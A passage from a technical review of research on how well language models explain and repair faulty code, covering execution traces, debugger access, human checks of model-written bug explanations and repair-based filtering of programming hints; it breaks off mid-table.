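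The explanations helped PaLM's own repairs less. A version trained to repair code directly from the traces, without writing explanations, did about as well in a single attempt, and slightly better on HumanEvalFix-Plus (44.5% against 42.5%). But writing explanations made the model's repairs more varied, so it solved more of the 1,468 problems when given ten attempts at each.

### Why the two gains differ

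PaLM's own repair rate rose by 26.1 points, but its explanations raised the smaller models' rate by only 6.3 points. The gain may be smaller partly because smaller models can't carry out every repair that a good explanation describes, but that can't be the whole reason, because they repaired 44.8% of the programs with GPT-4's explanations.

Much of the training probably improved PaLM's programming directly. The version without explanations and the comparison with GPT-3.5 both suggest this. After training, PaLM's repair rate was 6.4 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but its explanations improved the smaller models' results by only 2.2 points more. Judging explanations by how much they help small models also has a weakness, because an explanation that spells out the new code probably helps a small model more than a correct diagnosis that leaves the programming to it.

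People also rated the explanations for 104 of the repairs. Raters saw explanations from three models side by side without knowing which model wrote each one. They scored the account of the bug and the suggested fix, giving each 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

| Model | Average rating | Chosen as best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L before training | 0.35 | 6.7% |
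| PaLM 2-L after training | 0.51 | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 34.6% |

The explanations improved by more than the smaller models' results suggest, but with an average of 0.51, many were still wrong or incomplete. The repair rates may also be somewhat too high. Ni and colleagues chose the best version using the same 1,468 programs on which they report results, and MBPP has no hidden tests, so the model had access to every test its repair had to pass. During the ratings, they found repairs that passed the tests but were incorrect.

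### Later experiments with recorded traces

Later studies gave traces to other models and found smaller benefits, or none. Haque and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three collections of faulty programs, giving each model the failing test and its error message, with and without the trace. Adding the trace raised the share of repairs that passed all tests in only two of the six pairings of model and collection. Both were with GPT-4, whose share rose from 49.3% to 51.1% on one collection and from 52.9% to 55.8% on another. On the third, which consists of student programs, it fell from 79.1% to 73.7%.

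On two of the collections, failed repairs tended to have longer traces than successful ones. This may be because harder programs run longer, but a further experiment suggests that length itself matters. When GPT-4 condensed the trace first, it worked better than the error message alone in four of the six pairings. Moving the trace entries into comments beside the code, as in NExT, brought no consistent benefit. However, Haque and colleagues kept every pass of each loop in these comments, which lost much of the brevity that NExT's format was meant to provide.

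In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) contradict NExT more directly. They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on faulty programs and their corrections, with and without traces, and tested them on 378 repair problems from MBPP. Adding traces in NExT's format changed the repair rate by -1.6, 0 and +1.3 percentage points. Traces that described the run in words, line by line, improved the rate for all three models, but by at most 1.3 points, or five problems.

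The two studies used different training data, which may explain the disagreement. Ni and colleagues used explanations that the model had written and that had led to working repairs, whereas Wang and colleagues added the traces themselves. Wang and colleagues also put traces into the prompts of seven models without training them for it, and saw no benefit in 36 of 56 comparisons. That part of the study was small, as the single-attempt scores move in steps of 3.8 points, which suggests a test set of only 26 problems.

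Adnan and Kuhn studied when a trace helps, using programs that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to repair in five attempts and that still returned a wrong result. Their method, Breakpoint Debugging, puts the recorded values beside each line, much as NExT does, and adds the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. They compared it with six fresh attempts at the original problem, which use the same number of model calls. The table shows how many programs each approach repaired.

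| Benchmark | Failed programs | Fresh attempts | Trace of one failing test | Traces of all failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

The trace helped on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call many library functions. By these counts, models shown one trace repaired 29.5% of the failures, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%. The biggest model, with 72 billion parameters, gained the most over fresh attempts, repairing 58 programs with a trace and 34 without. Showing one trace worked better than showing all of them, which fits the finding by Haque and colleagues that shorter is better.

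Traces also reduced the anchoring that Verma had described. On BigCodeBench, the share of identical resubmissions fell from 28% to 8%.

On LiveCodeBench's competition problems, by contrast, the traces made almost no difference even on the visible tests, where 28.5% of the programs passed with traces and 27.8% without. For the hidden tests, the model received no trace and learned only that a test had failed. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that competition programs more often fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm or misread the problem. The trace then accurately records a program doing what the model intended. This is plausible, but they did not classify the causes of the failures, and they ran each experiment only once.

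### Giving the model a debugger

A debugger lets a programmer or a model choose what to record. The user can stop the program at a chosen line, look at the variables and continue one step at a time. Systems from 2024 onwards gave models some of this ability.

LDB, an earlier method that Zhong, Wang and Shang published in 2024, supplies the recorded values block by block instead of letting the model choose. The model judges each block before repairing the program. Chen, Tao and colleagues based their in-execution feedback on this design. On LiveCodeBench, two rounds of this feedback raised all four of their models' scores by only 0.5 to 1.6 points. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, GPT-4o gained 2.6 points and Llama 3 70B lost 1.6.

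Other systems let the model issue debugger commands itself. ChatDBG, for example, used GPT-4 to query a debugger and explain crashes. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as unreliable at first. In experiments with an environment called debug-gym, access to Python's debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

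The interface between the model and the debugger made a large difference. *InspectCoder* (2025) places a layer of software between the two that tracks the session. It reports relative gains of 5.1% and 60.4% over the strongest earlier method. When the model used the debugger directly, without this layer, the repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7%. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) likewise argues that agents need summaries of the program's state instead of a debugger's fine-grained output.

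### What strong models find by reading the code

The strongest recent models need such help less. Daxerer and colleagues placed 610 single-line faults in short Python solutions to LeetCode problems. To make it harder for the models to rely on remembered code, they also made 3,022 rewritten versions that behave the same but have, for example, new variable names or restructured loops. Three agents had to report the faulty line and explain the fault using the problem description and the code, without a failing test or an error message. The table gives the share of faults the agents located in the rewritten programs.

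| Agent's model | Code only | Debugger and test scripts optional | Told to use these tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The agents did so well with the code alone that the tools could improve almost nothing, although Luna and Qwen did benefit, mainly on programs with rewritten loops and conditions. Many of their mistakes on those programs involved double negations that looked like planted faults but worked correctly, as running the program would show. Agents told to use the tools used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When they could choose, they opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. Sol and Qwen usually ran a short script on chosen inputs instead, while Luna mostly just read the code.

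When the agents located the fault correctly, their explanations were nearly always right. A language model checked 195 of these explanations without knowing which agent or setting they came from, and judged that 192 identified the planted fault. One of the researchers verified its judgements. But the task was easier than most debugging, because the programs were short, the descriptions were precise, and the agents knew from the prompt that there was exactly one fault. The problems also date from before July 2024, so the models may have seen solutions in training. In a large project, where an agent cannot read everything closely, it may still rely on a failing test or a trace to find where to look.

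### Comparing 93 combinations of evidence

Porbeck and colleagues directly measured how evidence affects the explanations. They took 12 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, and translated them into Python by hand because models may have memorised the originals. Consistent with that concern, when the three models had no explanation to guide them, they fixed 72% to 78% of the Java bugs but only 31% to 50% of the translated ones.

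For each bug, the researchers prepared eight pieces of evidence: the code, the failing test, the error message, the function's documentation and four program slices. A slice is a selection of lines that may have contributed to a failure or been affected by it. The slices rely partly on a record of which lines ran, but they contain no variable values, so the study did not test full execution traces. The single pieces, pairs, sets of three and full set of eight make 8 + 28 + 56 + 1 = 93 combinations.

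Each model explained each bug three times from each combination, and each explanation received one point for each of the six criteria it met. Readability and grounding were scored using simple counts. The model that wrote the explanation judged it on the other four criteria.

DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited most from the code and the test. When it received two pieces of evidence, including the code raised its average score by 1.18 points and including the test raised it by 0.97. With three pieces, the gains were 0.99 and 0.80. Including the documentation lowered the score by 0.44 to 0.61 points. Grok-4.1-fast also benefited from the code and the test, and from a slice that combined the lines leading to the failure with the lines it might affect. The third model, gpt-5-mini, gained mainly from slices, and its best single piece of evidence was the error message.

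The code helps partly because a model that has neither the code nor a slice cannot see the program it is explaining. The result for documentation suggests that a general description of a function can distract a model from the particular failure. Still, more evidence was not harmful in general. DeepSeek and Grok wrote better explanations from all eight pieces of evidence than from any single one, and better ones from three pieces than from two.

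### Can the scores be trusted?

To check the judging, 12 people, mostly graduate students in computer science, rated 24 explanations written by gpt-5-mini on the four judged criteria. The raters had a short description of the true cause. All three models then judged the same explanations.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
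| Clear causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Concrete next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Brevity | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

The figures only weakly support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the models are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would agree with the people 91.0%, 78.1% and 90.3% of the time, because that is how often they gave a pass. The models' average agreement is lower on every criterion. Since most of the explanations were good, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models can recognise a bad one.

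The scores of gpt-5-mini raise a further doubt because two results are hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, its explanations from all eight pieces of evidence averaged only 1.4 points out of 6. In the rating study, however, both the people and gpt-5-mini itself passed most of its explanations from the same evidence on each of the four criteria.

The scores predicted whether repairs succeeded. Porbeck and colleagues had each model repair the bugs with and without its explanations, then compared the quarter of attempts with the lowest-scoring explanations to the quarter with the highest-scoring ones. These are the shares of successful repairs when the explanations came from three pieces of evidence.

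| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |

For DeepSeek, a poor explanation appears to have been worse than none, and a good one nearly doubled the success rate. Scores for cause and next steps predicted success better than scores for readability, brevity or references to the code. When explanations were based on a single piece of evidence, the gap between the lowest and highest quarters was 11 to 14 points and not statistically significant.

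The large gaps do not prove that the better explanations caused the better repairs. Easy bugs are easier to explain and to fix, so they may have ended up in the highest quarter. Using the same model to write the explanations, judge them and fix the bugs has a similar effect, because a model that does well at one of these tasks on a given bug is likely to do well at the others. The roughly 2,000 attempts per model also cover only 12 bugs, each confined to a single function, so the results are less certain than the number of attempts suggests. The researchers counted a repair as successful if it passed the one test that had exposed the bug, and did not rerun the projects' other tests.

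## How often are the explanations right when people check them?

The most direct test of an explanation is to have someone who knows the fault read it. The results vary widely with the model and the program. In 2023, researchers found that 40% of GPT-4's explanations of its own failures were obviously wrong. In later checks on short programs, people accepted more than 90% of the explanations. In large projects, current agents often find the right file but miss the cause, and people have rarely checked the agents' explanations.

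### GPT-4 and sixteen programmers

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) collected 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests. GPT-4 had written them for APPS, a set of programming exercises and competition problems. Sixteen people, 15 of them graduate students, explained what was wrong, and two people worked on each program. The researchers read these 80 explanations and 80 that GPT-4 had written about the same programs. GPT-4 also wrote 25 repairs from each explanation.

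| | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously inaccurate | 32 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Express uncertainty | 0 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Suggest a small change to the code | 54 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Suggest a large change | 18 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Repairs that passed the tests | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Repairs were 1.58 times as likely to succeed with human explanations as with GPT-4's. The ratio was larger for harder problems. Human explanations raised the success rate from 42.6% to 62.2% on introductory problems and from 3.7% to 14.7% on competition problems. GPT-4 never expressed doubt, so readers could not use its wording to tell its wrong explanations from its right ones.

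One of the wrong explanations was for a program that should print the name of the candidate with the most votes, but also requires the winner to have more than half of all votes. In the failing test, the winner has 4 of 11 votes, so the program prints "Runoff!" instead of the name. GPT-4's explanation was that the comparison operator should be "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". With that change, the program would still print "Runoff!", because it compares the winner's 4 votes with 5 (half of 11, rounded down).

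One participant made a different kind of mistake, identifying the right cause but suggesting a fix that would not work. In a problem about dividing cards between two players, the participant correctly saw that the program's starting value let one player take every card. The participant suggested starting from negative infinity instead, which would make the program return negative infinity every time. Olausson and colleagues counted this explanation as inaccurate.

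The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers looked for errors that were obvious at a glance, so both GPT-4 and the participants may have made more errors than were counted. The participants also saw the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before they wrote their own, and 28 of the 40 programs came from introductory problems. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest.

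### Checking a model's understanding against recorded runs

Checking explanations by reading them is slow, and readers can miss mistakes. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead asked models for statements about a program that a computer can check by running the program. They tested three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, on 832 bugs from Defects4J. The models could not run any code. Each model tried to repair the bugs while doing one of three additional tasks.

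- **Triggering tests:** The model reads the faulty functions and the related tests, then lists the tests that the bug causes to fail.
- **Executed lines:** The model reads the failing tests and predicts which lines of the faulty functions they execute.
- **New tests:** The model writes tests that should fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' corrected version.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
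|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with an exactly correct list of triggering tests | 23.0% | 33.2% | 40.9% |
| Average F1 score for executed lines | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| New tests that were valid | 30.5% | 34.6% | 48.4% |

The F1 score combines precision P, the share of predicted lines that really ran, with recall R, the share of lines that ran and that the model predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The first row gives the share of cases in which a model correctly listed the tests that failed, sometimes from among hundreds. One missing or extra test makes the whole list wrong. The row does not give the share of failing tests that a model can explain, because a model asked to explain a failing test is told which test failed.

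Predicting which lines will execute is closer to what an explanation needs, because it tests whether the model can follow the run. Cai and colleagues examined 44 predictions with F1 scores of 0.5 or lower, and 39 of them involved branches such as `if` statements. The models had misjudged which branch the test would take, and a recorded trace would have shown the correct one.

The new tests show whether a model can identify the conditions that trigger the bug. The researchers classified 185 faulty tests from a sample. Of these, 64 did not compile, which reveals little about how well the model diagnosed the bug. Another 46 left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. In one case, a function in the Java library Mockito failed when comparing an object with itself. Claude's test compared objects only with null, Java's value for "no object", which the function handled correctly.

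Models tended to give better answers when their repairs succeeded. When GPT-5's repair passed the developers' tests, its list of triggering tests had an average F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.21 when the repair failed. This doesn't prove that understanding caused the success, since some bugs are easier. Even when the repair passed, 46% to 68% of the new tests were invalid, depending on the model.

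Cai and colleagues also reviewed 812 repairs by hand and classed 590 of them, or 72.7%, as hallucinated, meaning that the repair did not compile, failed a test, or passed every test but departed from the behaviour the developers intended. About one in six of the 590 passed every test. These figures are for patches, and the models were not asked to explain the bugs in words.

The largest category was incorrect causal localization, in which the repair changed code that did not cause the bug. It accounted for 45.9% of the hallucinated repairs, or a third of all 812 repairs. The models made this error even though they received only functions that the developers had changed in the official fix, which made the bug easier to locate. But the reviewers inferred the mistaken diagnosis from the edit, so some of these models may have understood the bug and then edited the wrong line.

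### Scoring place, cause and change separately

A single right-or-wrong label can't record that an explanation was partly right, like the one about negative infinity, which gave the correct cause but the wrong change. Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs*, separately scored what each explanation said about the position of the bug, its cause and the change that repairs it. For each element, two of the researchers answered yes or no to whether the explanation was correct, whether it was complete and whether it was needlessly complex.

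They applied this rubric to GPT-5's repairs of 18 real bugs in Python programs for quantum computers. GPT-5 worked on each bug with four different combinations of evidence, which gave 72 explanations. Mutation results, one kind of evidence, show how small deliberate changes to the program affect its tests. The table shows how many of the 18 explanations per combination were correct on each element.

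| Evidence | Position | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, bug description and expected behaviour | 12 | 14 | 7 |
| The same, with the error message and stack trace | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| The same, with mutation results | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| All of the above | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Overall, GPT-5 was right about the bug's position in 71% of the explanations, its cause in 71% and the change needed to fix it in 39%. The score for the change may be low partly because the raters compared each explanation with the developers' fix, and GPT-5 may have described a different change that also worked. Adding evidence did not make the explanations of the cause more accurate, but with only 18 bugs, a difference of one or two bugs means little.

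The raters often disagreed. They gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, but two people who answer "yes" to most questions will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Yoshida and colleagues report a kappa of 0.48, which implies that chance would have produced agreement about 60% of the time. The two reviewers in the Defects4J study reached a kappa of 0.82 when classifying faulty repairs, but only 0.49 for faulty tests and line predictions.

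Raters still disagree when they know the true cause. The 12 raters in the study by Porbeck and colleagues had a description of the cause, but they agreed unanimously on whether an explanation identified the problem for only 42% of the explanations, and on the clarity of its causal chain for only 17%. Unanimity among 12 people is a demanding standard, but these results suggest that small differences in accuracy between studies may be due as much to the raters as to the models.

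The quantum-program rubric also has no separate question about how the cause led to the observed failure. That omission matters because the raters in Porbeck's study rejected the causal chain more often than the identification of the problem.

### Errors that recur

**Restating the symptom.** *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) asked five models to review short programs without any test results. When a model correctly rejected a faulty program, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with labels for the symptom and the type of bug. The explanations matched the symptom 91% to 100% of the time but the bug type only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the set of programs. The symptom is easy to match because a label such as "incorrect output" fits most faulty programs.

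An example in the paper suggests that the figures for bug type may be too low. A function should count the digits of a number, but its loop runs until the number equals 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation includes this condition and the correction, which is to continue until 0. A programmer could fix the function from this explanation, but it counts as a mismatch because it describes the fault as missing logic, while the label is "wrong value".

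**Some explanations describe events that did not happen.** The same explanation contains an error that the paper does not mention, which is that the loop also stops too early for the number 11223305. If the loop removes the last digit on each pass, as digit counters usually do, the number shrinks to 112, 11, 1 and then 0 without ever equalling 12, so the loop would never end. A recorded run would show the error. In the NExT experiments, output from PaLM 2-L before NExT training similarly referred to exceptions that were not in the trace.

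**An agent can blame the place where a failure appears.** In one bug in the plotting library matplotlib, saving and reloading a figure doubled its resolution on certain Macs. The official fix changes three lines in the code that prepares the figure for saving. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes an agent that instead changed how four files scale figures for display. None of the 19 agents in the comparison solved this task.

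The paper examines 12 tasks that no agent solved, though each needed only a simple patch. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they either patched the symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. These tasks were chosen because every agent failed, so they illustrate these errors but don't show how common they are.

An agent can look in the right place and still describe the wrong problem. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) includes a flaw in the data-transfer program curl, in which a request keeps pointing to memory after the program has freed it. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file. Four of them wrote that the program failed to free the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake, and the GPT agents described a logic bug.

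In 68% of the misses the researchers examined, the agent had reported a problem in a file that contained the root cause, but the judge decided it was a different problem. The researchers did not recheck all of these decisions. The agents were also reviewing proposed code changes, so they had no failing test to explain.

Some critiques are wrong because the reviewer invents a requirement. For example, a reviewer might object that `mean_of_top` counts equal scores twice, although nobody asked for duplicates to be removed. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14.1% of them, the model added a requirement that was not in the task, and in 11.7% it misread a real one. In the largest group, 48.2%, the model claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it.

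Asking for an explanation made some models more likely to invent faults. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 35.9% of the correct MBPP programs when it gave only a verdict, and 74.1% when it also had to explain it. Llama 3.1 8B also became stricter, but the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed, and the rate for Mistral Small fell. A sound failing test prevents this error, since a program that fails one is faulty.

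A model can also write the same invented requirement into both its repair and its test, so that the test passes even though both are wrong. Nine of the 185 faulty tests that Cai and colleagues classified passed with the model's own repair but failed with the developers' fix.

### Explanations for learners

Models often do well on students' programs, which are usually short and have a clear purpose. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) describes FLAME, a system that marks faulty lines in students' code and explains them. One author checked samples from two collections and judged the explanations correct in 59 of 65 cases (90.8%) and 52 of 55 cases (94.5%). Both rates depend on the judgement of one person, who helped develop the system.

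Other studies measure how people respond to error explanations. For *Better Debugging* (2024), people rated 176 reports about crashes on a scale from 1 to 5. For the final version of the system, 96.8% of the scores for how reasonable the explanation seemed were 4 or higher. But a wrong explanation can seem reasonable. For example, the critique that attributed the 3.0 from `mean_of_top` to an off-by-one slice might well have received a 4.

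*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compares Python's standard error messages with versions that a language model rewrote for programmers of different skill levels. It measures how well people correct the code and how they rate the messages' readability, tone and mental effort. These measures are useful for teaching but don't show whether the explanations were true. *Debugging Without Error Messages* (Salmon, 2025) studied how effective explanations are when the model sees the faulty code without the error message, but it used GPT-3.5, which is too old to indicate how current models perform.

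### What current models get right

The best recent evidence from large projects is about locating the fault. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. Agents received the incident report, any logs or stack traces that came with it, and the code from before the fix, and had to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people labelled the correct blocks for each failure and then resolved their differences.

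GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, its answers included 86.1% of the files with a labelled fault, 72.6% of the faulty blocks and 58.2% of the faulty lines. An agent can raise these scores by naming more code. GPT-5.5, for example, named an average of 3.6 blocks per diagnosis, with a precision of 37.3%. In 75 of the 120 cases, the report had no usable stack trace from inside the project. Agents often settled early on a plausible explanation near the symptom and rarely recovered if they had started in the wrong part of the code.

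An agent might name the wrong block and still explain the failure correctly. To find out how often this happened, the researchers reviewed 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that included none of the labelled blocks. They did not look at the scores during the review. Sixteen diagnoses were wrong or incomplete. The other four described how the failure arose but blamed a different point in the code. The review did not include diagnoses that named the right block, whose explanations could also have been wrong.

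In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) planted one or two faults in the navigation software of a simulated robot, hid the code, and gave four current models measurements of how the robot behaved. The models had to choose the cause from a list. The measurements were enough to rule out every wrong answer, but the models were right on only 27 to 38 of 94 tasks.

When the models also received a table of the measurements that each possible cause would produce, they were right on 89 to 94 tasks. They did not do detectably better when they used their own predictions of these measurements. This suggests that the models could compare a cause with the evidence but struggled to work out what each cause would lead to, which is the step that links cause to evidence in a critique.

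In an example from an earlier set of tasks, the robot had two faults: it steered too weakly, and it was missing a line of code that slowed it down in turns. Claude Opus 5.5 ruled out the missing line because the robot never exceeded its maximum speed. But another line enforced that maximum, so the robot would have stayed within it with or without the missing line. Most debugging is easier because the programmer can read the code. On 50 of the 94 tasks, the models also had to name two faults to get credit.

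*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests a wider range of agents but uses a model as the judge. Fourteen agents looked for bugs in interactive software by using it. GPT-5.6 Luna compared the record of each run with a description based on the official fix, and judged that the agents had identified the root cause in 43.8% of runs. The other 56.2% is not an error rate for explanations of a known failure, because in many of those runs the agent never reached the feature that contained the bug.

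By contrast, in the study by Daxerer and colleagues, 192 of 195 explanations identified the planted fault in a short program once the agent had found the right line. The case that matters most for critique labels lies between these two, where a current frontier model reads a failing test from a real project and explains the fault in words. Nobody appears to have published a human-checked count of how often such explanations are right.

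## How can an explanation be checked by the fix it implies?

A computer can partly check an explanation, because a good explanation implies a change to the code, and tests can show whether that change works. Since 2023, researchers have used this kind of check to filter explanations for students and, more recently, to score models that write critiques.

### Repairs with and without the critique

A repair check needs a faulty program, a critique, a set of tests and a fixer.

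1. The fixer tries to repair the program n times without the critique.
2. It tries another n times with the critique.
3. The computer runs the tests on every repaired program. Without the critique, n₁ attempts pass, and with it, n₂ attempts pass.
4. The difference between the two pass rates estimates how much the critique helped.

For a critique c, the gain is

gain(c) = P(pass | code, c) − P(pass | code) ≈ n₂/n − n₁/n

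where P(pass | code) is the probability that an attempt passes when the fixer sees the code but not the critique. A fixer that reads about the ascending sort in `mean_of_top` should pass more often than one that sees only the code. One that follows the off-by-one critique would fail.

Without step 1, a high pass rate might only mean that the bug was easy. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) tests a simpler kind of help than a critique: the output of fault localization, which indicates where the fault may be. It compares repairs with and without this help across 18 combinations of six localization methods and three repair models. The help lowered the share of bugs repaired in 17 combinations, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and raised it by 0.40 points in the other. Someone who saw only the runs with help might have credited the localization methods with repairs that the models could make anyway.

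Repeated attempts are necessary because a fixer's output varies. Suppose a fixer succeeds half the time, with or without a certain critique. If it makes one attempt each way, there is a 25% chance that the attempt without the critique fails and the one with it passes, which would look like an improvement. More attempts reduce this problem, but slowly. If both pass rates are p and the fixer makes n attempts each way, the standard error of the estimated gain is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, this is 0.22 with ten attempts each way and 0.07 with a hundred. Ten attempts each way can therefore reveal only large effects.

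### Ten simulated students

*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair check for programming hints. GPT-4 acts as the tutor and writes the hints, and the weaker GPT-3.5 simulates ten students. The real student receives a hint only if it helps the simulated students fix the program.

The system runs the student's program on the tests and records the first failure, with the input, the actual output and the expected output. GPT-4 then writes ten repaired programs, and the system picks the one closest to the student's program from those that pass the tests. GPT-4 uses the failing test and the chosen repair to write an explanation of the bug, and then a one-sentence hint that leaves the student something to work out. The student sees only the hint, but the check uses the explanation, which is more detailed.

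GPT-3.5 tries to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. The system accepts the explanation if

n₂/n ≥ n₁/n and (n₂/n ≥ 0.5 or n₂/n ≥ n₁/n + 0.25)

The first condition rejects explanations that make the repairs less successful. On its own, it would accept any explanation when a program is so hard that n₁ is 0, even one that leads to no repairs. The second condition therefore requires that at least half the attempts succeed or that the pass rate rises by at least 0.25, which means at least three more passes in ten attempts.

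The table applies the rule to invented counts for `mean_of_top`.

| Passes without explanation | Passes with explanation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Accepted | More passes than before, and over half succeed |
| 1 | 3 | Rejected | Under half succeed, and the rate rises by only 0.2 |
| 8 | 6 | Rejected | Fewer passes than before |
| 9 | 9 | Accepted | No fewer passes than before, and over half succeed |

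In the last row, the explanation added nothing. It could be the critique that only restates the symptom, and the fixer would still repair the function nine times out of ten. The rule is suitable for keeping harmful hints away from students, but it doesn't show that an explanation was useful.

In one real case, a program meant to recognise palindromes, words that read the same backwards, accepted every word because it reversed a list of letters in place and then compared the list with itself. GPT-4 explained the bug and suggested passing a copy of the list to the reversing function. GPT-3.5 repaired the program twice without the explanation and six times with it, so the system accepted the explanation.

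In another case, a program that should merge two strings by alternating their letters started with the wrong string whenever the first was shorter. GPT-4 blamed the way the program cut off the remaining letters, but its suggested replacement selects the same letters. The repaired program that GPT-4 was given also changed this step, which may have misled it. GPT-3.5 had repaired the program eight times out of ten by itself, but never did with this explanation.

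When the system rejects an explanation, it generates new repairs and a new explanation, for up to three attempts in total. For the merging program, GPT-3.5's passes fell from eight, six and five to zero in the three attempts, so the student received no automatic hint. Phung and colleagues suggest that a human tutor could take over in such cases.

### How much of the gain came from checking

Phung and colleagues tested the system on 79 faulty student programs in three sets. Two experienced tutors rated whether each hint was correct, informative, easy to understand and not too revealing. Precision is the share of delivered hints that met all four criteria, averaged over the two raters. Coverage is the share of programs for which the student received a hint.

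| Method | 25 basic algorithms | 24 text-matching programs | 30 data analysis programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| With failing test | 72.0% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| With failing test and repaired program | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| With both, after checking | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| *Coverage after checking* | *76.0%* | *87.5%* | *73.3%* |

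The other methods had 100% coverage. After checking, the system's precision was slightly higher than the human tutors', but it delivered only 19 to 22 hints per set, so a single hint changes precision by about five points.

Much of the improvement came from giving GPT-4 the failing test and the repaired program. On the basic algorithms, this evidence raised precision by 16.0 points, and the check, including the repeated tries, added another 12.7. On the text-matching programs, the evidence added 6.3 points and the check 5.9. On the data analysis programs, the evidence added 15.0 points and the check only 2.2.

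The check also withheld good hints. On the data analysis programs, GPT-4 with both kinds of evidence produced 28 good hints and two bad ones. After checking, the students received 21 good hints and one bad one. Someone collecting explanations as training data can discard many good ones without much harm, but withholding a good hint may leave a student without help.

These figures are for hints, but the raters also judged the detailed explanations for the basic algorithms. GPT-4 alone explained the bug correctly in 58% of cases. This rose to 66% with the failing test, 82% with the repaired program as well, and 91.1% after checking. The 91.1% is probably slightly too low, because the paper also reports that 92.1% of cases had both a good hint and a correct explanation, and that share can't be higher than the share with a correct explanation.

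Phung and colleagues also changed parts of the check one at a time. When they dropped the comparison with n₁ and required only that half the attempts succeed, precision on the basic algorithms fell from 94.7% to 86.8%. On the text-matching programs, this version accepted a hint for every student, and precision was 91.7%, the same as with no check. The change made no difference on the data analysis programs. The exact thresholds seem to matter less. The simplest rule, n₂ ≥ n₁, gave a precision of 95.2% on the basic algorithms and raised coverage to 84.0%, but it lowered precision on the data analysis programs to 92.3%.

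With only one try instead of three, coverage fell to between 48.0% and 60.0%, while precision fell by at most three points.

### The forerunner for syntax errors

*Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (Phung, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) presents PyFiXV, an earlier system designed for mistakes such as missing brackets, which stop Python from reading a program. PyFiXV did not compare repairs made with the explanation to repairs made without it.

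PyFiXV uses Codex to repair the program and explain the repair. Codex then simulates a student by attempting the repair ten times, given the faulty program and the explanation as its instruction. PyFiXV accepts the explanation if at least h of these attempts match the original repair exactly, apart from details such as spacing and comments.

An explanation passes the check if it leads back to one particular repair, so the check requires no tests. This works for syntax errors because they usually have short, obvious corrections. Logic errors often have several good repairs, and requiring an exact match would wrongly reject most of them.

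The threshold h lets a teacher choose between precision and coverage. Phung and colleagues set h and the randomness of Codex's output using expert ratings on a separate part of the data, aiming for a precision of at least 70%.

| Student programs | Precision before | Precision after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
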